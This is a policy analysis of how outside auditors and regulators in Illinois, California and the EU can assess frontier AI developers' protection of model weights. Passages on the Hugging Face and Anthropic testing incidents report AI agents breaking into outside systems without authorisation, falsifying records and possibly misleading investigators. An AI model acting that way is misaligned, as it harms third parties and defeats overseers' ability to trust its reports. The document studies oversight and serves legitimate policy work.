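The act sets only a minimum for what the report must include, so an auditor can add an opinion. Suppose she confirms the forty names and all four reviews, but notices that anyone who stole one of those employees' passwords could copy the weights from home, and the framework has no commitment covering this. She could write in her report that the protection is weak. The developer could then redact the passage on cybersecurity grounds, and her confidentiality agreement might stop her from telling the state herself. The act's whistleblower protections cover the employees who manage a developer's safety risks and don't mention auditors.

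However, if the developer promises in its framework to stop state-backed hackers or to match protections to a model's capabilities, the auditor has to judge how strong the security is.

The auditor must check a company's public statements as well as its framework, because Section 10 bans false and misleading statements. If a company's website claims that its weights are safe from any government, the auditor must consider whether the claim breaks that ban.

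A developer that makes only narrow promises and avoids boasting can therefore probably keep the audit from assessing whether its security is adequate. Some developers will promise more anyway, because customers and investors want to know that a company can protect its models.

### A federal substitute

Like California's SB 53, the Illinois act would let developers comply by following a federal standard that a state agency has designated. California allows this only for incident reports, while in Illinois following the standard counts as complying with the whole act.

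The federal document must require independent audits, but only of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", which doesn't mention frameworks or the protection of weights. A developer might therefore satisfy Illinois with a federal audit that didn't cover how it protects its weights. The agency could prevent this by refusing to designate such a document, on the ground that its audits weren't "substantially equivalent" to those in the Illinois act.

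### California's voluntary verifiers

SB 813, which became law in California on 9 September 2026, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate auditors with expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system and in choosing the methods for doing so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the act, calls these auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs). The act doesn't require any company to have an audit.

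By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them. It must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Applicants must also explain which tests and methods they propose to use. Possible grounds for suspension include misrepresentation in audit reports, poor record-keeping and "lapses in cybersecurity", which presumably refers to the auditor's own systems.

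The deadline applies only to the criteria, so no one has to be designated by then. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the same day, and the first developers to do so will probably have to choose without California's list. Later, designation as an IVO could help show that an auditor has the competence Illinois requires.

An IVO's designated expertise comes closer to addressing adequacy than the Illinois compliance audit does. Assessing a model's risks requires asking how severe the harm could be, as well as whether the developer kept its promises. But an expert in what a model can do isn't necessarily qualified to assess how someone might steal it, and the definition doesn't mention theft. The agency could fill this gap through the working groups it must convene to help identify standards. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety.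 If they recommended a standard for protecting weights that specified which attackers to defend against, California would have an official answer to a question that SB 53 leaves open, although no developer would have to adopt the standard.

IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to disclose what they found at particular companies. An audit that a developer commissions voluntarily may therefore stay private unless the developer publishes it or a court demands it.

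### What an audit would prove in court

The main legal benefit of hiring an auditor under SB 813 is modest. If someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Read literally, this covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever its results. A court would surely want to see the results too, because a company looks worse for ignoring a careful audit than for never commissioning one.

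The clause applies to harm from a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of a system. If thieves stole a model and used it to hurt people, the victims would complain that the developer stored it badly, and the clause doesn't list storage, though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does. A judge could still admit the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence, so the omission may not change the outcome.

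The first version of SB 813 to address AI would have given private certifiers much more power. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each would have certified AI models and applications under its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, and withdrawn the certificate from any that no longer met its requirements. Each plan would have had to address cybersecurity and "exfiltration", which usually means a model's weights leaving the developer's control.

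In that version, certification was an affirmative defence, which a developer could have used to defeat a lawsuit over injury or property damage. The next version made it a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the victim showed otherwise. In practice, a private body would have first decided what reasonable care required, and victims, who usually know little about a developer's security, would have had to prove that decision wrong. Certifiers would also have competed for developers' business, which could have rewarded the less demanding ones.

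Legislators later replaced the Attorney General with a proposed state commission and dropped the presumption. Their last major change gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would also have put in charge of auditors. The final law leaves the decision about reasonable care with the court.

### The register of auditors

AB 1405 became law on the same day as SB 813. It directs the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify. An Illinois audit might also qualify if the developer used one framework for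 both states and wanted the auditor to check it against both laws.

Registration is not a test of quality. An auditor submits a description of its services, its certifications and the standards it uses, and the agency publishes them with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. The substantive rules apply to how registered auditors work. They are more detailed than those in the other two acts:

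| Subject | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Agency considers how the auditor manages conflicts | Banned if likely to impair independence |
| Fees | May not depend on the result | Market rates; may not depend on the result | Reasonable pay allowed |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Banned |
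| Taking a job with the developer | No specific rule | No specific rule | Banned while working on the audit |
| Former employees of the developer | No specific rule | No specific rule | Must wait 12 months if they were responsible for what the audit covers |
| Expertise | Experience with experts in frontier model safety | Staff with sufficient technical expertise | Team must have the specialised skills the audit needs |

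A registered auditor must report the results, the evidence for them, and whether the company implemented and followed the internal safety standards that the audit covers. Where appropriate, the auditor must also suggest measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. "Deficiency" is broader than Illinois's "deviation" and could cover a weak protection as well as a broken promise. But the audit's scope limits what the auditor examines, and the act leaves that scope to be set in each audit.

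The report must also disclose its limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. In an audit of weight security, this would let a reader see, for example, that the auditor had read the developer's policies but never saw the systems that store the weights. However, the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so the state doesn't receive a copy automatically. The auditor must keep the supporting records for ten years.

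Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, if the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Other auditors can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General, after notice and a chance to correct the problem.

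### The dispute over timing and cost

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) summarised the objections of an industry coalition that included CalChamber and TechCA. The coalition called the bill "premature and fundamentally flawed" because it would impose mandatory audits before there were comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight. It expected expensive and inconsistent audits that would damage trust in auditing itself. These objections were to AB 1405, but they apply at least as well to SB 813, under which the state picks expert auditors.

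Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, replied through her office that independent audits could improve transparency and reduce risk in AI, as financial audits had done in capital markets. Her bill would set minimum standards for transparency, competence and ethics.

The coalition exaggerated what the bill required, since the bill only regulated audits that other state laws required. Its complaint about missing standards was stronger. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but nobody has agreed on comparable rules for a developer's defences against a foreign state. Waiting for such rules also has a drawback, because auditors learn partly by auditing. Legislators seem to have accepted some of the objection, since they moved the start date from 2027 to 2029 and told auditors to apply recognised industry standards "to the extent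 appropriate standards are available".

The accountancy board also worried about inconsistent audits and overlapping regulators. The final law's special treatment of accountants probably addresses those concerns. The final law also dropped the 2025 version's ban on auditors taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. It lets them accept one as soon as their work on the audit ends.

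According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, the Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate was for the July 2025 version of the bill, so the enacted law may cost more or less. Registration fees can't exceed the reasonable costs of running the programme, but even $5 million would be a lot for a small profession. If fifty auditors registered and their fees had to cover that amount, each would owe $100,000 a year.

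### Promises outside the statutes

Developers have also promised outside scrutiny that no state requires. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes an external auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI said that month that they would embed outside evaluators in-house. An embedded evaluator could see more than a yearly auditor by watching staff make decisions instead of reconstructing them from records.

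A state could enforce such a promise if the developer wrote it into its frontier AI framework. The California, New York and Illinois laws all require a framework to cover the use of third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of protections, and a developer that broke that part would risk a penalty. If the promise appears only in a speech or a blog post, an attorney general would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements, and a company that meant the promise when it made it but later changed its mind would have a good defence.

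## Can outside auditors tell whether a developer would withstand a capable attacker?

Outside auditors can show that a developer's security is weak, but they can't show that it would stop a state-backed attacker. If an auditor's team copies the model weights, a capable thief could presumably do the same, but if the team fails, a better one might still succeed. A failed attempt is better evidence of security when the testers are more skilled and have more time and access, but such tests cost more money and expose more of the developer's secrets. Readers of an audit also have to trust the auditor, whom the developer usually chooses and pays.

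### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework that only forty named employees can reach the weights, that the weights stay in isolated storage, and that special hardware limits how fast data can leave it. An auditor wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal them anyway. She has five main sources of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

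| What the auditor does | What she might learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reads policies | The rules exist and cover the obvious routes | Whether anyone follows them |
| Samples records | The list has forty names and the reviews took place | Whether a thief could use a route that leaves no record |
| Interviews staff | Engineers share a login when they are in a hurry | What staff haven't noticed or won't admit |
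| Inspects systems | The data limit works, but an old backup sits outside it | Which software flaws only the attacker knows about |
| Commissions a simulated attack | A working route to the weights, if the testers find one | Whether a stronger team would find another |

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. They warn that a review based only on organisation charts, board minutes and public statements would probably miss compliance gaps, because these describe what a company intends to do. Interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish, can uncover habits that nobody has written down. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, but they may also stay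 silent because they fear retaliation or will profit from a product launch.

The most revealing evidence about a developer's security is also the most sensitive. An auditor who knows where an old backup is stored, for example, is worth spying on. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at publicly listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure isn't specific to auditors, but it gives developers a legitimate reason to restrict auditors' access to their most important systems.

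An auditor has to turn a vague promise into something measurable before testing it. One method is to list controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not. For a promise to protect the weights from insiders, the controls might include a quarterly review of the access list and a second person's approval for every copy. The auditor then tests a random selection. This checks whether the controls are in place, not whether they are adequate to stop, for example, a bribed engineer with a cooperative colleague.

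Homewood and colleagues confine their proposal to compliance and leave the question of whether a developer would withstand a capable attacker to a separate "adequacy review". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders had put little work into assessing whether a developer's protections were sufficient against a clearly defined threat, and that developers' claims about their protections were often too vague to verify.

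### Why a failed break-in proves little

In a simulated attack, or penetration test, a company hires experts to try to break into its systems under agreed rules. This is the closest an auditor can come to directly testing whether security is good enough. The testers look for any route to the model weights, including ones nobody thought to mention in the framework, and they can combine several minor weaknesses into a serious one.

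Brundage and colleagues point out that if testers break in easily, the defences would probably fail against real attackers of similar skill, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the defences would probably hold.

An auditor can learn very little when testers fail to break in. Suppose she thinks a developer is equally likely to be at SL3 on RAND's scale, which stops criminal syndicates, or at SL4, which stops most state-sponsored operations. She hires testers about as good as a criminal syndicate. Suppose also that they would fail 95 percent of the time against SL3 and 99 percent of the time against SL4. If they fail, the probability that the developer is at SL4 rises from 50 percent to only 51 percent (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95)), because they would almost certainly have failed at either level. If they get in, the probability falls to about 17 percent (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05)).

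Better testers make a failed attack more informative. If they would breach a developer at SL3 in 60 percent of attempts and one at SL4 in 10 percent, their failure raises the probability that the developer is at SL4 to 69 percent. But such testers are scarce and expensive, and they have to obey the law and finish by an agreed date. An intelligence service can threaten an engineer's relatives abroad, wait two years for him to get into debt, or tamper with a server before it reaches the developer.

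An auditor can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start. She might give them the password of one of the forty employees, or control of a machine inside the network, assuming that a state would get that far somehow. The test then measures how well the remaining defences hold. This is a better test of resistance to a state, but someone still has to decide how large a head start is realistic.

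### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion. The forecasts in the last column date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would soon follow.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What it could miss | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
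| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, internal records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
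| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

If the very uncertain cost estimates are roughly right, an AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as Illinois's maximum penalty of $1 million for skipping a first audit. Legislators therefore can't rely on that fine alone to make developers pay for a thorough audit, although later violations carry a higher penalty and few large developers would want the publicity.

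These levels measure how confident readers can be in an audit's findings, whereas RAND's measure how secure the developer is. An AAL-3 audit could establish that a developer's security is only at SL2, and readers could then be very confident that the weights are poorly protected. A brief AAL-1 audit might suggest that a developer has reached SL4, but nobody should rely on that finding.

The upper assurance levels are designed largely to catch a developer that deceives its auditor, but even an entirely honest developer can be easy to steal from. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown flaws in widely used software may remain even at AAL-3, where auditors directly verify all the important security measures. Intelligence services collect such flaws. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would need to take part at AAL-4, partly to provide national security information. That could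 include what foreign services can do, which a private auditor mostly has to guess.

For the near term, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors should be able to detect negligence, basic failures of security controls and some gaps between policy and practice. This would be useful because state-backed attackers exploit basic weaknesses too, but it wouldn't show that they would fail once the developer had fixed those weaknesses. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might benefit from more demand for audits, but they openly acknowledge these limits.

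An audit's accurate conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or twice-yearly reviews for slow-changing matters such as a company's general security, with extra reviews after major changes or incidents. The yearly audit in Illinois fits the first part of that schedule. But if a developer moves its weights to a new data centre a month after the audit, the published report will still describe security at the old one.

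### Who could do the work

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on their suitability for compliance reviews. Three of their five criteria matter most here:

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants, such as KPMG | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluators, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
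| Consultancies, such as McKinsey | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms, such as Holistic AI | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms, such as NCC Group | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No type of firm scores high on all three, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combinations, such as an accounting firm working with an AI evaluator. That pairing makes sense for checking compliance, but it lacks the professional network attackers needed to judge whether security is adequate, and none of the five criteria measures their skill. A team judging whether a developer could withstand a state attacker would need a security firm to attack the systems. The AI evaluator could estimate what a thief could do with the model, which affects who would try to steal it. The accountants could check the records and manage the audit.

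A security firm's ownership can rule it out as an auditor. Homewood and colleagues list Mandiant among the firms that could conduct reviews, and note that it now belongs to Google. Mandiant could not independently audit Google's own models, and OpenAI or Anthropic might hesitate to show their defences to a competitor's subsidiary.

The organisations that evaluate AI are also small. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Most outside assessments concerned what models can do and how they behave, so the people who do them aren't necessarily experts in protecting model weights.

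The conventional security industry is much larger. Its standard products include SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over its customers' data, and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Brundage and colleagues call these practices mature and note that some leading developers use them, but they found outside review of protections for model weights "far less developed".

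### What developers let outsiders publish

According to Homewood and colleagues, by May 2025 Anthropic held an ISO 27001 certificate and OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls. Technology companies commonly advertise such certificates but show the underlying reports only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Other outsiders know that a company passed, but not which systems the auditor examined or how hard anyone tried to break in, so the certificate alone isn't enough to place the developer on RAND's scale.

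An audit can also miss important weaknesses if its scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that carefully protects the service its customers use but leaves its weight storage and training systems comparatively exposed. An auditor who looked only at that service would correctly find it secure but miss the weaknesses elsewhere. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

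METR, which reviews AI models, once read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. A security auditor could do the same without revealing any weakness in the developer's security. In Illinois, where the developer redacts its own audit report before the state sees it, the attorney general would learn from such a statement whether the company had hidden anything it shouldn't have.

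### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues note that this pressure can be strongest on small firms, which may get much of their income from one large client. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because they want to protect their reputations, but this is not always enough. Brundage and colleagues recall that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

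The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. As safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify inaccurate auditors. Yet plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests some auditors didn't take them all.

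Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. Half of the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system with four features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
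2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent actually did.

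The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding better auditors. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The authors think the plants realised that the regulator would now receive accurate reports.

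Duflo and colleagues introduced all four features together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. The repeat readings may be especially hard to apply to AI. A second technician can check a pollution reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but there is no comparable measurement of security, and a second team of testers might fail to get in for the same reasons as the first.

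The lesson about incentives seems to apply better to AI. Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, much as Gujarat's old system did. Random assignment would be awkward with only a handful of developers and secrets that few people should see, though a state could draw the auditor from a small pool of vetted firms. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators' funds and an industry levy as other ways to pay auditors, but don't recommend one. None of these would help an honest auditor who lacks the skill to judge what a nation-state attacker could do.

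### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI brought in outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

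The visit was originally planned for two days, and OpenAI initially supplied about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for what they wanted.

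They did at least test whether the material was complete, by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to trace each one to a record in their set. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An auditor who receives a developer's access logs could similarly choose events she knows about from another source and check that they appear in the logs.

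With this access, the investigators could establish roughly how many agents took part, how they cooperated and what they were trying to achieve. They could not say whether OpenAI's security was good enough, because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and OpenAI's plans for fixing the problems. It also excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, perhaps the most relevant event for judging how well the company could protect its weights.

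The terms also let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. Declining a fee therefore didn't free METR from pressure, because the developer still decided whether to let anyone in.

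There was too much evidence for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also estimated that about 7 percent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified in small ways. Audits of weight security could face the same problem, because a skilled intruder would have a strong reason to alter the logs that an auditor samples.

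According to The Decoder, METR has also said that a fuller investigation would look for the root causes of the behaviour, consider whether the developer's planned fixes would address them, and possibly take weeks or months. Six days was enough for a credible account of what the agents did, but judging OpenAI's defences would have needed a different scope and more time.

### When the outside test goes wrong

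Outside testers can also create security problems. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had reached the internet in connection with a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. It was the second such disclosure by a major AI lab that month (Nolan, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, 2026).

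The third party was Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests of AI models. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access switched on, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six of them involved the three incidents.

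The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had apparently been in the records for about three months before anyone looked for it. An audit that confirmed only that test records and a review procedure existed might well have missed the problem too.

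Irregular was testing Anthropic's models, not auditing its security, so the episode is weak evidence of how well it would perform an audit. It does show that two expert organisations can each misunderstand what the other has set up. A simulated attack on weight storage carries a similar risk, because testers who copy real weights to show that they can have created another copy to protect. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible rule for any developer that gives testers access to its systems.

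### Whether an imperfect audit beats self-assessment

Supporters of outside audits can reply that letting developers assess their own security is worse. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators had delegated so much of their work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A developer's security team could face the same pressure before a product launch.

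An outside audit can also improve security before the auditor finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Plants in Gujarat polluted less once the regulator was likely to receive accurate readings. A developer that expects an auditor to count the names on its access list will probably count them itself beforehand.

But a bad audit can add almost nothing. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator considered the audit reports useless for enforcement, and they did limited harm because hardly anyone believed them. A favourable report on a frontier developer could do more harm if officials, customers or a court took it as evidence that the weights were safe from foreign governments.

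Outside auditors can find ordinary failures, such as shared passwords, forgotten backups and reviews that nobody carried out. Company insiders have reasons to overlook these failures, and attackers of every kind use them. Auditors are less able to judge whether a developer would withstand an attack by a leading intelligence service, because the developer's own engineers may understand its defences better than any auditor who visits for a few months, and neither knows exactly what the service can do.

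Much then depends on how the auditor words her conclusion. She can support a narrow statement such as "Four testers with one employee's password and six weeks did not reach the weights. They did not attempt bribery or examine the hardware suppliers." She can't support "the weights are secure against state attackers". Brundage and colleagues give similar sample conclusions that state the length of the test and the access given. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. An attorney general could compare the auditor's conclusion with what the developer has told the public, and could ask in court why nobody tested the other routes.

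## By what standard does the EU AI Office judge security, and with what powers?

The AI Office judges whether a developer's security is "adequate", the standard in Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the Code of Practice names the attackers it means to stop, and the Office can object that the choice is too modest for the model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to back such an objection with formal requests, evaluations, orders and fines. But the power to evaluate covers access to a model, and it may not let officials inspect the buildings and networks where a developer keeps its weights.

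### From "adequate" to "acceptable"

Recital 115, in the act's preamble, lists dangers but not attackers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) cites Recitals 114 and 115 for the principle that developers should take appropriate measures throughout a model's life and update them as capabilities grow. Protection adequate for a half-trained model may therefore be inadequate for the finished one.

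The Code's chapter on safety and security also requires a signatory's security to make the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". Four risks always count as systemic: large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The developer makes the first judgment about what risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and describe the security each tier would need. It must then justify accepting the remaining risk, with a safety margin in case someone gets around the protections. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has promised not to go on developing, selling or using the model until it is.

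Adequacy in this sense depends on what the model can do as well as how it is protected. The same security could be adequate for one developer but inadequate for another whose model, unlike the first, could help a novice make a pathogen.

### The developer names the attacker

Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors", and it must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. None of the American state laws requires a developer to specify which attackers it aims to stop.

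The developer therefore can't omit insiders, and it can omit foreign intelligence services only if it doesn't expect them to attack, a claim that becomes harder to defend as its models improve. But the Code doesn't specify how capable the attackers in each group are. A hobbyist and a rich ransomware gang are both outsiders who don't work for a state, so a developer could name that group and prepare only for its weaker members.

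The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), presented in March as the basis for the final round of drafting, appears to have required at least SL3 on RAND's scale, the level that stops criminal syndicates and insiders, or an equivalent. If so, the drafters removed this minimum before July. The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance. Developers must explain how far their protections align with such guidance, but they don't have to reach any level.

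Some of that minimum may remain in a vaguer form, because the two groups that every security goal must cover are roughly the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. The Office could also decide that nothing below SL3 is adequate for a particular model, since the Code doesn't limit the AI Act. A developer would reply that the drafters could have made SL3 the minimum and chose not to.

The Office learns of the choice from the Model Report, which a signatory must prepare before it puts a model on the market. The report describes the Security Goal, the protections and how they meet the goal. The signatory must also give the Office an unredacted copy of its general safety and security framework. The Code doesn't require the signatory to wait for the Office's approval, so the Office may reach its view after the model is in use.

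Suppose a new model can find unknown software flaws as well as a strong team of professionals. The developer's Security Goal covers criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and its protections would stop both. The Office could argue that intelligence services are "expected" thieves of such a model, so the goal falls short of the Code. It could also argue that the security is inadequate under the act itself because the risk of theft remains too high. The developer couldn't answer the second argument by proving that it did everything it promised.

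So the developer chooses which adversary to defend against, and the Office can reject that choice. It is harder to predict how much security the Office would demand. If it demanded protection against states, the developer would probably reply that no private company can reliably keep out a leading intelligence service. Article 55 contains no exception for protection that is out of reach, and the Code's rule against proceeding while a risk is unacceptable suggests that a developer that can't provide this protection should stop. But insisting on this could mean forbidding the most capable models altogether, so the Office seems more likely to accept less than full protection against states.

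### Twenty-five objectives

A signatory to the European Commission's Code must pursue its 25 security objectives, whichever attackers the signatory names. Each objective has at least one specific measure.

| Group | Objectives | Examples of the listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | 6 | A register of every place that holds a copy, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
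| Software and people with access to the weights in use | 4 | Checks at least every six months on who and what has access, limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | 4 | Background checks, barriers that keep a model from copying itself out |
| Assurance | 7 | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of employees' integrity |

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in its Model Report. The Office can't judge the substitute without looking at the Security Goal, because an objective such as "prevention of unauthorised copying" is much harder to achieve against a spy with an administrator's password than against a careless employee.

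Several measures are also conditional. Developers must carry out simulated attacks only "as appropriate", and they need outside security reviews only if their "internal expertise is inadequate", which they initially judge for themselves. The list doesn't require isolated storage for the weights, one of RAND's measures for SL4. A developer could probably do everything on the list and still be vulnerable to an intelligence service. But if its security goal includes protecting against such a service, completing the list isn't enough, because its protections must also meet that goal.

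A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. As freely available models improve, more older closed models become exempt.

The Code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities. A model might do worse than a freely downloadable rival on general tests but better at designing pathogens, so its theft would still matter. The Code calls for an interpretation focused on systemic risk, so the Office could reasonably insist on comparing the dangerous capabilities. The exemption also applies only to the Code. The developer would still have to provide adequate cybersecurity under the act, though it could argue that little is required when a more capable model is free to download.

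### What signing is worth

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory that took every listed measure could still be found to have inadequate security. But the Commission would damage its credibility if it fined a company for security that matched its own Code.

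Departing from the Code isn't automatically an offence. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the conduct that can lead to a fine, which includes infringing the act but not breaking the Code. To fine a developer for departing from the Code, the Commission would have to show that the departure left the developer's security inadequate. When it sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the developer made under a code, which gives companies a modest reason to sign.

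The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in ways other than following the Code. A company that doesn't sign never has to write a Security Goal, but it could hardly persuade the Commission that its security is adequate without explaining which thieves its protections would stop. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described the Code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice. If the Office agrees, it will in effect judge companies by the Code even if they haven't signed it.

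A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, would carry more weight. A provider that complied with it would gain a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers. The Commission would then have to explain why the provider's security was inadequate, rather than the provider having to show that it was adequate.

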